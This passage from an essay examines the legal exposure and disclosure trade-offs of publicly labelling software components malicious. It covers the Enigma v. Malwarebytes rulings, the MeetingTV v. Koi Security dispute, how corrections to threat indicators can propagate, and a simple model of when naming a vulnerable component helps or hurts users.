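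The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2021) notes that Enigma had publicly reported sending cease-and-desist letters to other security companies that classified SpyHunter as a threat. Those classifications give some support to Malwarebytes's claim that it acted in good faith, though the other companies could have made the same mistake. The letters also show that a software publisher can pressure security companies without suing them.

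In 2023 the Ninth Circuit revived Enigma's claims of false advertising, deceptive business practices and interference with business relations. It rejected the claim of interference with contracts because Enigma's customers had cancelled their subscriptions and asked for refunds, which is not a breach of contract. It also agreed with the district court that "potentially unwanted program" was too vague to be a statement of fact.

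### Are "malicious" and "threat" statements of fact?

Both sides of the 2023 decision relied on an earlier case about a company that reviewed nutritional supplements. The company gave products up to five stars and awarded a medal to manufacturers that met two conditions, one on manufacturing practices and one on laboratory certification of labels. The Ninth Circuit treated the stars as opinions, because the company had to decide which criteria to use, and the medal as a statement of fact, because a manufacturer either met the two conditions or didn't.

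The majority, in an opinion by Judge Richard Clifton, argued that malware labels are more like the medal:

1. A commercial statement can be false advertising if it is specific enough to be proved false.
2. When a security program calls something "malicious" or a "threat", a reasonable user will take this to mean malware.
3. Malware is software that somebody created to gain unauthorised access to a computer for a nefarious purpose.
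4. Whether a program fits that definition is a question of fact, so Enigma should have the chance to prove that its programs don't.

Judge Patrick Bumatay agreed that the statement has to be provably false, but thought judges should treat doubtful cases as opinions. He also disputed that users would take the labels to mean malware. Malwarebytes had called Enigma's domains malicious, not its programs, and Bumatay compared calling a website malware to "calling a street address a criminal". Malwarebytes' user guide also explained that some "threats" are not malicious.

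The majority has the better argument about what users understood. Enigma's customers had asked why its software was "being detected as malware", and most people who see a security alert don't read the manual. Malwarebytes's default settings also treated detected programs as malware.

Bumatay's objection to the definition of malware is stronger. He pointed out that the majority counted adware as malware, although adware often pays for useful free software and users may have agreed to it in the terms and conditions. The word "threat" is even less precise, and Enigma cited an official US glossary with at least 20 definitions of it. The majority insisted that Enigma's products either threatened users' computers or didn't. Bumatay replied that green also either is or isn't the best colour, but that is still a matter of taste.

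In *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, Goldman adds that lawyers have long disagreed about what "unauthorized access" means. He also criticises the majority for admitting that judges aren't cybersecurity experts and then confidently defining the field's terms. The majority answered that Enigma had alleged a meaning accepted in the industry, which Enigma would still have to prove later.

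Each position fits some software. A skill that secretly sends saved passwords to a stranger is malware by any sensible definition, but experts could reasonably disagree about a program that exaggerates problems to sell a subscription. The majority's definition also makes the developer's purpose part of the factual dispute. In the postmark-mcp case, anyone could read the line of code that copied users' email, but it was less certain who had added it. Someone who calls a component malicious should therefore expect to argue in court about the developer's intent as well as the code.

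A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.*, criticizes both opinions. It argues that Bumatay's approach could extend free-speech protection to automated corporate statements with no obvious limit, perhaps even to chatbot output, and that the majority's approach could discourage security companies from flagging borderline programs. It adds that the ruling could increase liability for defamation as well as under advertising law, because defamation also requires a false statement.

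Goldman makes a similar argument about legal costs. By 2023 the case had lasted nearly seven years without getting past the question of whether Enigma had a valid claim. Vendors can avoid such costs by approving doubtful programs, especially those from competitors. MeetingTV is now suing Koi, which exposed the ClawHavoc campaign. The incentive is plausible, but nobody has measured how many harmful programs vendors have approved because of it. According to Enigma, Malwarebytes began flagging SpyHunter 5 in 2018, during the lawsuit. This is only weak evidence against Goldman's argument, because Malwarebytes had already won the first dismissal.

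### Competitors, researchers and registries

The Lanham Act covers only commercial advertising or promotion, so in 2024 the district court had to decide whether a label inside a security program could count as either. Malwarebytes argued that the labels were part of its product and that only existing customers saw them. Enigma replied that most of those customers had the free version, which Malwarebytes used to sell the paid one. The scan results listed Enigma's programs as threats near an "Upgrade Now" button.

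The court found these allegations sufficient for the case to continue. The labels concerned specific products, Malwarebytes stood to gain from them, and they appeared where it was trying to make a sale. Goldman, in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, objects that the same label would then count as advertising in the free version but not in the paid one. Tushnet, in *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*, calls it an edge case but distinguishes the free trial from a free sample of a database, because customers pay for the upgrade to have programs removed, whereas they pay for a database to get more information.

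A security vendor that competes with the publisher of the tool it flags therefore takes the greatest risk. The vendor may lose Section 230 protection if its motive was anticompetitive, and it can be liable for false advertising even if it honestly believed its label was accurate. A company that sells security tools and publishes defensive skills, as Prompt Security does with ClawSec, could bring a false advertising claim against a rival whose scanner flags those skills.

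Publishers who name only companies they don't directly compete with still face some risk under the Lanham Act. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that the Act doesn't require direct competition, as long as a false statement harms the plaintiff's sales or commercial reputation. Reviewers who earn commissions can also be advertisers. In Enigma v. Bleeping Computer, a New York federal court let the lawsuit proceed in 2016. The posts at issue criticised Enigma's product, recommended alternatives and linked to places to buy them, and the court treated them as advertisements.

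The Lanham Act mostly doesn't apply to academics who have nothing to sell. The 2024 order distinguished Malwarebytes's labels from ordinary information by citing earlier cases about a film database, a drug database and a free program that told users about secretly installed software. An earlier court had compared that program to a consumer magazine. Researchers can still be sued for defamation or trade libel, and Section 230(c)(2) won't help them much because publishing a paper doesn't block anything.

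Registries have the best claim to that protection when they block a download. It is less clear how far it covers what they write about the block. The court in Asurvio applied it to the labels as well as the blocking, but a blog post accusing a publisher of theft would be much harder to describe as a filtering tool. A court could also treat a registry that offers its own skills as a competitor of the publishers it blocks.

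Another part of Section 230 protects services from liability for information that somebody else provides. This may protect a registry that displays another company's scanner verdict with clear attribution, but it probably doesn't protect the registry's own statement, based on that verdict, that a publisher is a criminal.

### England and Germany

Publishers can also sue outside the United States, where whoever made the accusation often has to prove more to defend it. Under England's Defamation Act 2013, the person suing must show that the statement caused serious harm to their reputation or is likely to. The UK Supreme Court held in 2019 that this depends on the statement's actual effects as well as the meaning of its words. A company that trades for profit must also show actual or likely serious financial loss. A company whose free skill earned nothing might be unable to show this unless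 the warning also lost it other business. An individual developer would not need to show financial loss.

Once a publisher passes that test, English law is harder on the accuser than US law. The court presumes that the statement is false, so the accuser has to prove that it is substantially true, and the publisher doesn't have to prove negligence. The honest opinion defence requires that the accuser indicated what the opinion was based on and that an honest person could have held it on the facts that existed at the time. Accusers also have a defence if they reasonably believed that making the statement public was in the public interest. Contacting the publisher first and reporting its reply would help to show this.

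German law also distinguishes facts from opinions. Section 824 of the Civil Code makes people liable for false factual claims that endanger a business's credit or livelihood if they knew or should have known the claims were false. An exception can apply if the speaker didn't know the claim was false and the speaker or the audience had a legitimate interest in the information. Product testers have wide freedom to publish unfavourable opinions, provided that their tests are neutral, competent and aimed at accuracy, under a 1975 court decision about Stiftung Warentest, the country's main consumer-testing organisation.

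German law is also stricter with competitors. Under its Act against Unfair Competition, a company that makes a damaging factual claim about a rival's product generally has to prove it is true. A German university that tested skills by a published method would therefore be in a much better legal position than a security company that tested a rival's skills.

US courts generally won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as US law does, or the defendant would have lost in the United States anyway. This helps a researcher whose home and savings are in California, but not a vendor with an office in London or Berlin.

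### Three ways to word the same finding

Suppose a researcher tests inbox-tidy 2.3.0, a fictional email-sorting skill from a company called Larkfield Tools. The skill sends copies of all 20 test emails to an outside address that its documentation doesn't mention. The researcher doesn't know why.

| Type of claim | Wording | Legal exposure in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Charge of malice | "Larkfield Tools built inbox-tidy to steal its users' email." | High. It accuses a named company of a crime, and the test doesn't show who added the feature or why |
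| Observed behaviour | "In our test on March 3, 2026, inbox-tidy 2.3.0 sent copies of all 20 emails to logs.example.net. Its documentation doesn't mention this." | Low if accurate. The researcher can publish the file hash and network records so that others can check |
| Judgement under disclosed criteria | "We advise against using inbox-tidy 2.3.0 with private email. We consider what a skill sends out, whether it tells users and whether they can stop it. Our test results are below." | Low to moderate. The advice is an opinion, but the test results must be true |

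The charge of malice could be wrong even if the test was perfect. Larkfield might have left a debugging feature switched on by mistake, or an intruder might have altered the release. If the company had planned the theft, truth would be a defence, but the researcher would have published without knowing whether the charge was true. A competitor that made the same charge in its advertising could be liable even if it sincerely believed the charge.

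The description of the skill's behaviour can still cause trouble if it leaves out something important. For example, the skill may have copied the emails only because the researcher had turned on a backup option. Omitting that would mislead readers even if every sentence were accurate, and the Lanham Act also covers statements that are literally true but likely to mislead. A careful researcher would publish the settings as well as the result.

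The form of the criteria affects whether a judgement counts as opinion. Advice that weighs several considerations is closer to opinion, like the supplement reviewer's stars. If the researcher instead labelled a skill "unsafe" whenever it sent data to an undocumented address, the label would be closer to a statement of fact, like the medal, because a court could check where the skill sent data. With good network records, the researcher might be happy to defend the label as fact.

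A label can still be legally risky when its criteria are published. Malwarebytes argued in 2024 that its website had explained what "malicious" and "threat" meant, but the court thought it too early to decide whether this had prevented users from being misled. A security vendor would do better to explain its criteria next to the label and not show an "Upgrade Now" button on the same screen.

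## Why a wrong accusation is hard to withdraw

Careful wording protects an accused publisher only if people see it. A security product that imports a finding usually takes the domain or package name and drops the explanation. It may then keep blocking that name long after the researcher has corrected the original article. MeetingTV, a US videoconferencing start-up, says this happened after Koi linked one of its domains to a Chinese hacking operation, and is suing Koi over the damage.

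### How one finding becomes many

Threat researchers often publish a list of indicators of compromise with their reports. These are domains, internet addresses, file hashes and other details that suggest an attack if they appear on a network. Security companies load the lists into their products, which then block matching traffic automatically. This protects customers quickly, but it also quickly spreads any mistakes in the lists.

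Koi Security's *DarkSpectre*, published on December 30, 2025, blamed one Chinese group for three campaigns of malicious browser extensions with more than 8.8 million victims in total. Koi also described a new campaign, the Zoom Stealer, which collected links, passwords and participant lists from online meetings. It listed meetingtv.us among the campaign's domains and called Zoomcorder, MeetingTV's recording service, the operation's "public-facing front".

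News sites repeated the findings. The Hacker News' *DarkSpectre Browser Extension* (2025) quoted Koi's phrase "corporate espionage infrastructure", and CyberInsider's *DarkSpectre extensions harvest meeting data from 2.2 million browsers* described Zoomcorder as a front for the campaign.

On January 2, the UAE Cyber Security Council followed with a warning, *DarkSpectre Browser Extension Threat Campaign* (2026), and a file of indicators ready to import. It advised organisations to block known malicious domains and pass the information on to subsidiaries and partners. The council wrote that it "has observed" the campaign, but it described no investigation of its own and cited only Koi's article. A reader of both could easily conclude that a government had confirmed Koi's findings.

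Other researchers built on Koi's list. CircleID's *Divulging the DNS Secrets of DarkSpectre* counts 12 domains in the list, which is correct only if meetingtv.us is included, and uses them to search for more. A search that starts from a wrongly listed domain can cast suspicion on unrelated businesses that share a server with it. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and hacking groups, also cites Koi's report in its *DarkSpectre* entry.

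In *«Публичный фасад» китайской мафии*, Antipov (2026) reports that MeetingTV's founder and chief executive, Michael Robertson, says language models now repeat the accusation too. Robertson has an interest in the case, but the claim is plausible. A chatbot that searches the web may find an old news article instead of Koi's corrected page, and a model that answers without searching depends on text its developer collected months earlier. Developers can't delete one claim from a trained model as easily as a vendor can delete a line from a block list.

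### Evidence that vendors copy labels

In 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky described an experiment in which it created 20 harmless files, deliberately labelled ten of them as malware and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal, where antivirus companies can see how their rivals label a file. Ten days later, up to 14 other companies were also flagging the ten files. Kaspersky accepted that over-sensitive detection rules might explain some of these results, but concluded that the other companies had been influenced by what they saw on VirusTotal.

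A larger study gives indirect evidence. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tracked more than 14,000 files on VirusTotal for a year, recording each day how 65 engines labeled them. Some groups of engines agreed so closely that the researchers warned against treating their verdicts as independent. The agreement may come from copying, but it may also arise because some companies license another company's engine. Both studies looked at files, and vendors may handle lists of domains differently.

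When vendors copy each other's labels, weak evidence can look strong. Suppose each independent verdict of "malicious" multiplies the odds that a component is harmful by nine. Five independent verdicts would multiply the odds by 9^5, or 59,049. If four of the five vendors copied the first, the odds should rise only ninefold, but a user would see five "malicious" labels in both cases.

### MeetingTV v. Koi Security

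| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 30, 2025 | Koi publishes its report |
| December 31 | Vendors begin blocking MeetingTV's domains, according to MeetingTV |
| February 12, 2026 | Koi removes one MeetingTV domain from the report and adds a correction |
| March 18 | MeetingTV sues Koi in a federal court in Southern California |
| April | Palo Alto Networks buys Koi, and Koi asks the court to dismiss the case |
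| May 13 | MeetingTV files an amended complaint, with Palo Alto Networks as an additional defendant |
| Early June | Some vendors have lowered their labels from malicious to medium risk, but others have not |
| Around the end of June | Palo Alto Networks asks the court to dismiss the case |

No court appears to have published a ruling on the dispute since then. The December 31 date comes from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1587* (2026), which relies on MeetingTV's own allegation.

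Robertson says Koi didn't contact him before publishing its report, according to Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*. He says he discovered the report only because companies blocked his services and he wrote to them to find out why. Most didn't answer, but one replied that it had acted on Koi's report and sent him the link.

Before suing, MeetingTV asked Koi to update the report and to contact the vendors that had labelled its domains as malicious, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*. In a correction on February 12, Koi said that the domain had appeared in code it analysed, but that it had found "no evidence" of a connection to the malicious infrastructure or the hacking group. By July, Koi had also removed its references to Zoomcorder.

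The correction came 44 days after the report, and almost four months later vendors still disagreed about the domain. Robertson told Axios there were "hundreds of lists" and he often couldn't tell which company used which. Some vendors told him their business customers would expect them to keep blocking it. He says the companies still blocking MeetingTV include Verizon and Palo Alto Networks, which now owns the company that withdrew the finding.

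A correction that only some companies act on does little for a videoconferencing service. If one company in ten still blocks the service, a call between people at ten different companies has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of including someone who can't connect.

#### The disputed browser extension

Koi's original argument began with 18 extensions that sent meeting data to the same place, an operation it associated with meetingtv.us and Zoomcorder. Koi then connected the operation to the Chinese group through one of the 18, Twitter X Video Downloader, which also contacted infinitynewtab.com, a domain from an earlier Koi investigation.

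MeetingTV says this extension doesn't exist, that none of the identifiers in Koi's report matches it, and that Koi never supplied the technical details MeetingTV asked for. But Koi's list includes a Firefox extension whose identifier begins with "xtwitterdownloader". This suggests Koi had a real extension in mind, though it doesn't show what the extension did or which domains it contacted. Koi could help settle the question by providing a copy of the extension.

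The link would be fairly weak even if the extension existed. Koi described infinitynewtab.com as a legitimate site that provided features users wanted, and said the hackers had reused it across many extensions. Another developer's extension might have contacted the site for an ordinary reason.

#### Did AI cause the error?

MeetingTV blames Wings, a Koi system that uses AI to analyse software. It alleges that Wings invented the connection and that Koi published it without enough human checking. It also claims that Koi released the report during acquisition talks to show off Wings and raise Koi's price, according to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*. Palo Alto Networks paid $400 million for Koi, according to Asokan (2026), *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings*.

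Axios found no direct evidence in MeetingTV's court filings that AI produced the disputed findings. MeetingTV infers AI use from discrepancies in the report, but a person could have made the same mistakes. Palo Alto Networks declined to answer Axios's questions about Koi's use of AI.

The allegation against Koi has also spread without its qualifications. TechRadar's headline, *The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance*, presents as fact that an AI tool hallucinated the link. If the court finds that a human analyst made the error, Koi too will have trouble correcting the record.

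#### Koi's defence

Koi argues that cybersecurity research is protected speech, that it never accused MeetingTV of being the attacker, and that vendors may have had other reasons for the blocks. Palo Alto Networks similarly argues in its own motion that the report "is safety research, not competitive mudslinging," as quoted in CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*. That wording may be meant to distance the case from disputes between rivals, such as the one between Enigma and Malwarebytes.

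The court could accept the free-speech argument without deciding whether the report was accurate. On the main factual point, Koi has already conceded that it has no evidence against the domain it removed.

The second argument only partly fits the report's wording. Koi called Zoomcorder "a legitimate recording service", but also a "monetization channel" for the operation, which could lead readers to think that the service's owner was working with the hackers. And a firewall blocks a listed domain whether its owner is a criminal, a victim or a bystander.

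Koi suggests the blocks may instead have come from past online complaints about MeetingTV's platform or from research by another security company, Proofpoint, that had also labelled MeetingTV as malicious. Robertson says he resolved the Proofpoint dispute quickly. One vendor sent him Koi's article, which is good evidence that the report caused at least one block. To show how many others it caused, MeetingTV would need the vendors' records of when they added each domain and where they got it. Many small vendors may not have kept those records.

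### What a correction must do to work

A correction has to reach everyone who imported the original claim, but editing the article reaches only people who visit it again. Anyone who copied the list on December 31 still has meetingtv.us in their database, and removing the domain from Koi's page doesn't notify them that they should delete it. The researcher should send the correction through every channel that carried the warning, including any registry, database or government agency known to have passed it on.

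Software also has to be able to read the correction. STIX, a common format for exchanging threat information, has fields for marking an indicator as revoked and for when it stops being valid, which a list at the bottom of a blog post usually lacks. Anyone who imports labels should record the source of each one, as GitHub does with malware advisories, so they can find and reverse everything that came from a faulty report. Once the researcher has withdrawn the claim, a "disputed" status, like the tag on CVE records, would be too weak because many products would keep blocking the tool or model.

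Finally, the researcher should explain what was wrong. A vendor that sees only "revoked" can't tell whether the domain was always harmless or whether its owner has cleaned up after an attack. It also can't tell which other findings depended on the same mistake. Koi's note did this fairly well, because it separated what Koi had observed (the domain appeared in code) from what Koi no longer believed (the domain belonged to the operation). Explaining how the error happened would have made the note more useful.

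Suppose the researcher later realises that inbox-tidy, the fictional email-sorting skill, copied the test emails only because a backup option was on. A useful correction could contain the following fields.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | inbox-tidy 2.3.0, with the registry, publisher and file hash |
| Status | Withdrawn on March 10, 2026 |
| Original claim | The skill copies email to an outside address without telling users |
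| What was wrong | The researcher had turned on a backup option, which the documentation describes |
| What is still true | The skill copies email to that address when the option is on |
| Action for importers | Remove the block and any label that relied on this report |

The withdrawal notice has to repeat the skill's name so that importers can find the entry to delete, but repeating the name links the skill to the accusation again.

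### Would these duties deter small research teams?

Researchers already have reasons to stay silent. MeetingTV is suing two of Koi's executives and the report's two authors personally, as well as the companies. X.Labs sued IPVM, a technology review site, over articles about a fever-detection device. IPVM won in the Ninth Circuit, but only after what the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press calls a "drawn-out legal battle". A team of two people might reasonably decide not to publish if they had to track down hundreds of block lists after every mistake.

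This is a good reason not to hold researchers responsible for every copy, but they should still issue a proper correction, since marking an entry as withdrawn and explaining why takes perhaps an hour. If the team published through a shared database such as OSV, the database could pass the new status on to its users. The rest of the work should fall on the companies that sell products built on other people's findings, since only they know what they imported.

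Vendors have little incentive to correct wrong labels. A vendor that unblocks a dangerous domain may lose customers, while one that keeps blocking a harmless domain gets complaints mostly from the domain's owner. Expiry dates would help. If an imported label lapsed after, say, 90 days unless somebody renewed it, many errors would disappear without the researcher having to contact anyone. But attackers could wait out the 90 days, so vendors would need to recheck the most dangerous entries before they expired.

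The law can also reward prompt corrections. In California, people who sue a newspaper or broadcaster for libel or slander generally have to ask for a correction first. If the outlet publishes one in time, they can recover only specific financial losses. The statute covers news publications and broadcasts, so it probably doesn't cover a security company's research blog. A similar rule for security research would give a small team a reason to admit a mistake quickly instead of waiting for its lawyer.

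Reliable corrections would let researchers publish warnings earlier, because they reduce the harm of a false accusation. Researchers should publish when the probability that a warning is true is at least c / (c + b), where c is the harm a false warning does and b is the harm a true one prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a true warning prevents four units of harm and a false one does one unit for each month it circulates. If a false warning circulates for six months, researchers should be at least 60% sure before publishing. If everyone removes it within a month, 20% is enough.

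## Does naming a component help attackers?

Attackers read security warnings too. If a researcher announces that an MCP server lets strangers read its owner's files, users can switch it off, but anyone who wants those files now knows which server to look for. The case against naming a component for this reason has three premises:

1. Publication tells attackers something they didn't already know.
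2. Attackers can use the information before users act on the warning.
3. The harm this adds is greater than the harm the warning prevents.

The argument fails if any of these three claims is false. All three can easily be true of a vulnerable component, where the attackers are outsiders looking for a weakness to exploit, but they are rarely all true of a malicious one, because its publisher is usually the attacker.

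### A simple model

Consider the people who have a component installed when a warning comes out. Let q0 be the chance that one of them suffers harm if nobody names the component. Let q1 be the chance if somebody does name it and the user keeps it anyway. Finally, let a be the share of users who remove the component, or install a fixed version, before an attack reaches them. If removal ends the danger, the average chance of harm after naming is (1 − a) × q1. Naming therefore reduces harm when

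(1 − a) × q1 < q0, which is the same as a > 1 − q0 / q1

Suppose a flawed skill has 10,000 users, and each user's chance of being harmed is 1% if nobody names the skill (q0) and 10% if somebody names it and the user keeps it (q1). If nobody names it, about 100 people are harmed. If somebody does, about 500 are harmed when half the users remove the skill, 100 when 90% do, and 50 when 95% do. Naming the skill therefore reduces harm only if more than 90% of users remove it.

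Only the ratio of q1 to q0 affects this threshold.

| How many times naming multiplies the danger (q1 / q0) | Share of users who must act |
|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | Any |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 5 | More than 80% |
| 10 | More than 90% |
| 100 | More than 99% |

The probability q0 covers the whole period the problem would otherwise stay secret, so it rises if that period lasts for months and somebody else finds the flaw.

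### Malicious components

The publisher of a password-stealing skill learns nothing from a warning about what it can do. Naming usually leaves q1 equal to q0, in which case any removal reduces harm. When Koi exposed postmark-mcp, the attacker gained no new access to anyone's email, and every user who uninstalled the package stopped leaking messages.

Naming a component does help attackers in some cases. A thief who has collected thousands of keys but not yet used them has a reason to use them quickly once the owners know. Some malicious components also give anyone access to what they steal, for example by sending files to a server with no password. Publishing the exact address then helps strangers as well as victims. And if an attacker has let a domain lapse, someone who reads about it can buy it and take over the computers that still contact it.

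Even then, the danger can't rise much if it was already high, because q1 can't exceed 100%. If a skill would harm half its users if nobody named it, naming it at most doubles the danger, and helps if more than half of them act. If the skill would harm 90%, naming it helps if more than 10% act. The exceptions are therefore better reasons to choose carefully which details to publish than to stay silent.

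### Republishing and imitation on registries

The model includes only people who already have the component. On a registry, a warning might also lead to new victims. A malicious publisher can learn from it what reviewers caught and upload a changed version under another name, and imitators can copy a method that worked.

The publisher of a malicious skill probably learns little from a public warning, because the takedown already shows that somebody caught the skill. Attackers can also test a new version before uploading it, since VirusTotal accepts files from anyone and Cisco's Skill Scanner is open source. A detailed account of which phrase or file led to the skill's detection would be more useful to them than the name.

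Imitators have more to gain, especially from a report that reprints a malicious skill in full after the registry has deleted it. On ClawHub, the Snyk team found live skills that followed patterns another group had already reported. These may be copies, but they may also come from the original attackers or predate the report.

The model can also include imitation. If a skill has N users, naming it prevents roughly a × q0 × N cases of harm, provided q1 stays equal to q0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the skill has 1,000 users, that q0 is 20%, and that a, the share of users who remove it, is 60%. The warning then prevents 120 cases, so it does more good than harm unless imitators hurt more than 120 people who would otherwise have been safe. Nobody has measured how many people imitators actually hurt. A registry could estimate this by comparing how soon similar skills appear after silent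 and announced removals.

### Do attackers already know about a vulnerable component?

The classic evidence that publicity matters for vulnerabilities is a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș. They searched records from 11 million Windows computers for attacks on flaws that nobody had yet disclosed, and found 18 such flaws, 11 of them never before linked to attacks of this kind. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average, and some had gone unnoticed for up to two and a half years. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times.

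The study supports both sides. Some attackers knew about these flaws long before the public did, but many more began exploiting them once they were public. Because the study included only flaws that attackers had exploited in secret, it can't show how often secrecy prevents attacks.

Newer figures suggest that when attackers exploit a flaw, they often start by the day it is published. According to Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*, which cites the research company VulnCheck, 29% of the known exploited flaws of 2025 showed evidence of attacks on or before the day of the CVE record, up from 23.6% in 2024. These percentages exclude the great majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. For a typical bug in a small MCP server, publication probably does tell attackers something new.

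Silence about a flaw does the most harm when only attackers know about it. Attackers exploited a flaw in cPanel, a web hosting control panel, from February 23 to April 28, 2026, according to webhosting.today's *The cPanel zero day was active for 64 days before anyone knew* (2026). The flaw had no identifier or advisory, so security scanners had nothing to look for. Hosting companies that hadn't been monitoring their login records had no automatic way to find out later whether they had been targeted.

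AI makes it harder to assume that a flaw will stay secret. In October 2026, the PHP project fixed two flaws in its programming language, which runs about 70% of websites. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let a stranger run code on a web server under the right conditions. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer saw the first signs of one of them in 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit it. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. Wiz, another company, found a further method 13 days later.

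Attackers with similar tools might have found the flaw that month too, but the coincidence is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because Calif was auditing PHP as part of an OpenAI programme and the two teams may have used similar models. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that a bug can become dangerous without anyone changing the code. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that the bugs went unfixed because nobody could exploit them, until Calif did so with the help of AI. Cross (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* that Wiz's researchers said the latest models had substantially lowered the barrier. A registry that sets aside a report as "not exploitable" should therefore review it when better models come out.

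### How quickly attackers use what they learn

On July 17, 2026, the WordPress project released an emergency fix for a flaw in its website software that let a stranger take over a site with one request. Patchstack, a company that protects WordPress sites, recorded the first attack attempts about 90 minutes later. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) notes that most administrators hadn't yet read the advisory. The decoy computers described in ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild* (2026) recorded nothing until the next morning, but by the following midnight they were receiving thousands of connections in a three-hour period.

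The attackers didn't need a detailed warning. The corrected code had been public for an hour and a half before the release, and Patchstack regards that change as the real disclosure because anyone could compare the old code with the new. Attackers can make the same comparison for most agent components, and a language model can compare two versions of a skill in seconds. Once a fix is public, leaving the component's name out of a notice hides the problem mostly from users.

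In 2006, Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang similarly reported that attacks spiked when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined.

PHP2Shell shows that how much naming a component helps attackers depends heavily on whether they can get a working exploit, a program that carries out the attack. The plan for a coordinated release failed two days before the planned date.

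| Date in October 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | First attack attempts, by one account |
| October 20 | The CVE identifiers circulate online, and details of the attack leak |
| October 21, before the official release | Chainguard, a software distributor, ships the fix to its users |
| October 21, 10:37 | The security company CrowdSec blocks its first attempt |
| October 21, 13:34 | The CVE records appear |
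| October 21, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix |
| October 25 | CrowdSec has recorded attempts from 1,187 internet addresses |

The October 17 date comes from *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). CrowdSec's later date doesn't contradict it, because the company had turned on its blocking rule only 24 minutes before the first block. It is unclear whether the early attempts could have worked. The PHP Foundation followed several exploits circulating on October 20 and found none that worked.

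The expected wave of break-ins didn't arrive that week. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a public exploit that worked reliably on an ordinary PHP installation. Half of the addresses sent only one request in five days, although the known methods need several, and from Friday the number of new addresses held steady at about 130 a day. With React2Shell, an earlier web flaw, the number of attacking addresses grew 27-fold between the second day and the sixth. The lack of a reliable exploit is the most likely explanation for the difference, but the comparison can't prove it because the two flaws differ in other ways.

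Withholding an exploit stops attackers who need one ready-made, but only delays those who can build their own. On October 26, CrowdSec knew of no confirmed break-ins. Two days later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported 24 compromised firewalls and attributed the attacks to hackers linked to China.

### Why attack counts overstate the danger

Attack counts may not be a good estimate of the model's q1 / q0. rfxn's *cPanel SessionScribe field notes week 1* (2026) reports that one type of attack went from fewer than ten events a day to more than ten times as many after April 29, when the CVE record and a working exploit both appeared. If a tenfold rise were used as q1 / q0, naming would have helped only if more than 90% of users acted.

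But the real value of q1 / q0 is probably much lower than the ratio of attempts, because many of the extra attempts hit computers whose owners have already updated, and ten attempts on one vulnerable server can break into it only once. In rfxn's data, servers with defences in place before April 29 received attempts but showed none of the later stages of an attack. The 100,000-fold increase from 2012 has the same limitation, since it is a ratio of attack volumes. Nobody has published values of q1 / q0 for agent components.

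The cPanel figures also don't separate the effect of the name from that of the exploit, because both were published on the same day. The effect of publicity is also unclear in a case involving XWiki, software for shared websites. VulnCheck reported on October 28, 2025 that a few attackers were exploiting a flaw in it, and many more had joined within two weeks, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Botnets, Miners, and Reverse Shells*. VulnCheck's report may have attracted them, but the attacks could have been spreading anyway.

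### Do enough users act in time?

The share of users who act on a warning varies widely. WordPress could force updates on users' sites, so Wordfence expected most sites to be no longer vulnerable in *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026). It also cautioned that heavy attack traffic didn't necessarily mean more successful break-ins. With most sites probably protected, publishing was clearly right even though the first attacks came within 90 minutes.

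PHP has no such mechanism. VirusTotal (2026) measured how much PHP is visible from the internet, and *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports the results. VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) disclosed a version so old that the project no longer fixes it, and only 85,000 were running the newest releases available before the emergency. Many servers don't reveal their version, so some of the others may also have been up to date. VirusTotal didn't measure how many of the servers an attacker could break into.

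Greig also cites an estimate by Cisco's research group Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched. If a can't exceed 50%, naming reduces harm only if it less than doubles the danger to everyone else. That would be a serious argument for silence if the details could have been kept secret, but by October 21 they were already circulating and attackers were trying to build exploits, so q0 had risen whether or not the project published anything.

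Chainguard's early release divided people for a related reason. It protected more of Chainguard's own customers but, in the foundation's view, let attackers study the fix while everyone else waited. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploits justified the decision. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports are not credible. Even if they were true, Barnes argues, an immediate release for everyone would have been better, because Chainguard's early release left most PHP users exposed.

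Governments can order organizations to fix flaws. On June 10, 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. Agencies must maintain a continuing process for handling flaws that CISA lists as known to be exploited and must meet the directive's deadlines, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*. The directive doesn't bind companies in general or people who install skills at home.

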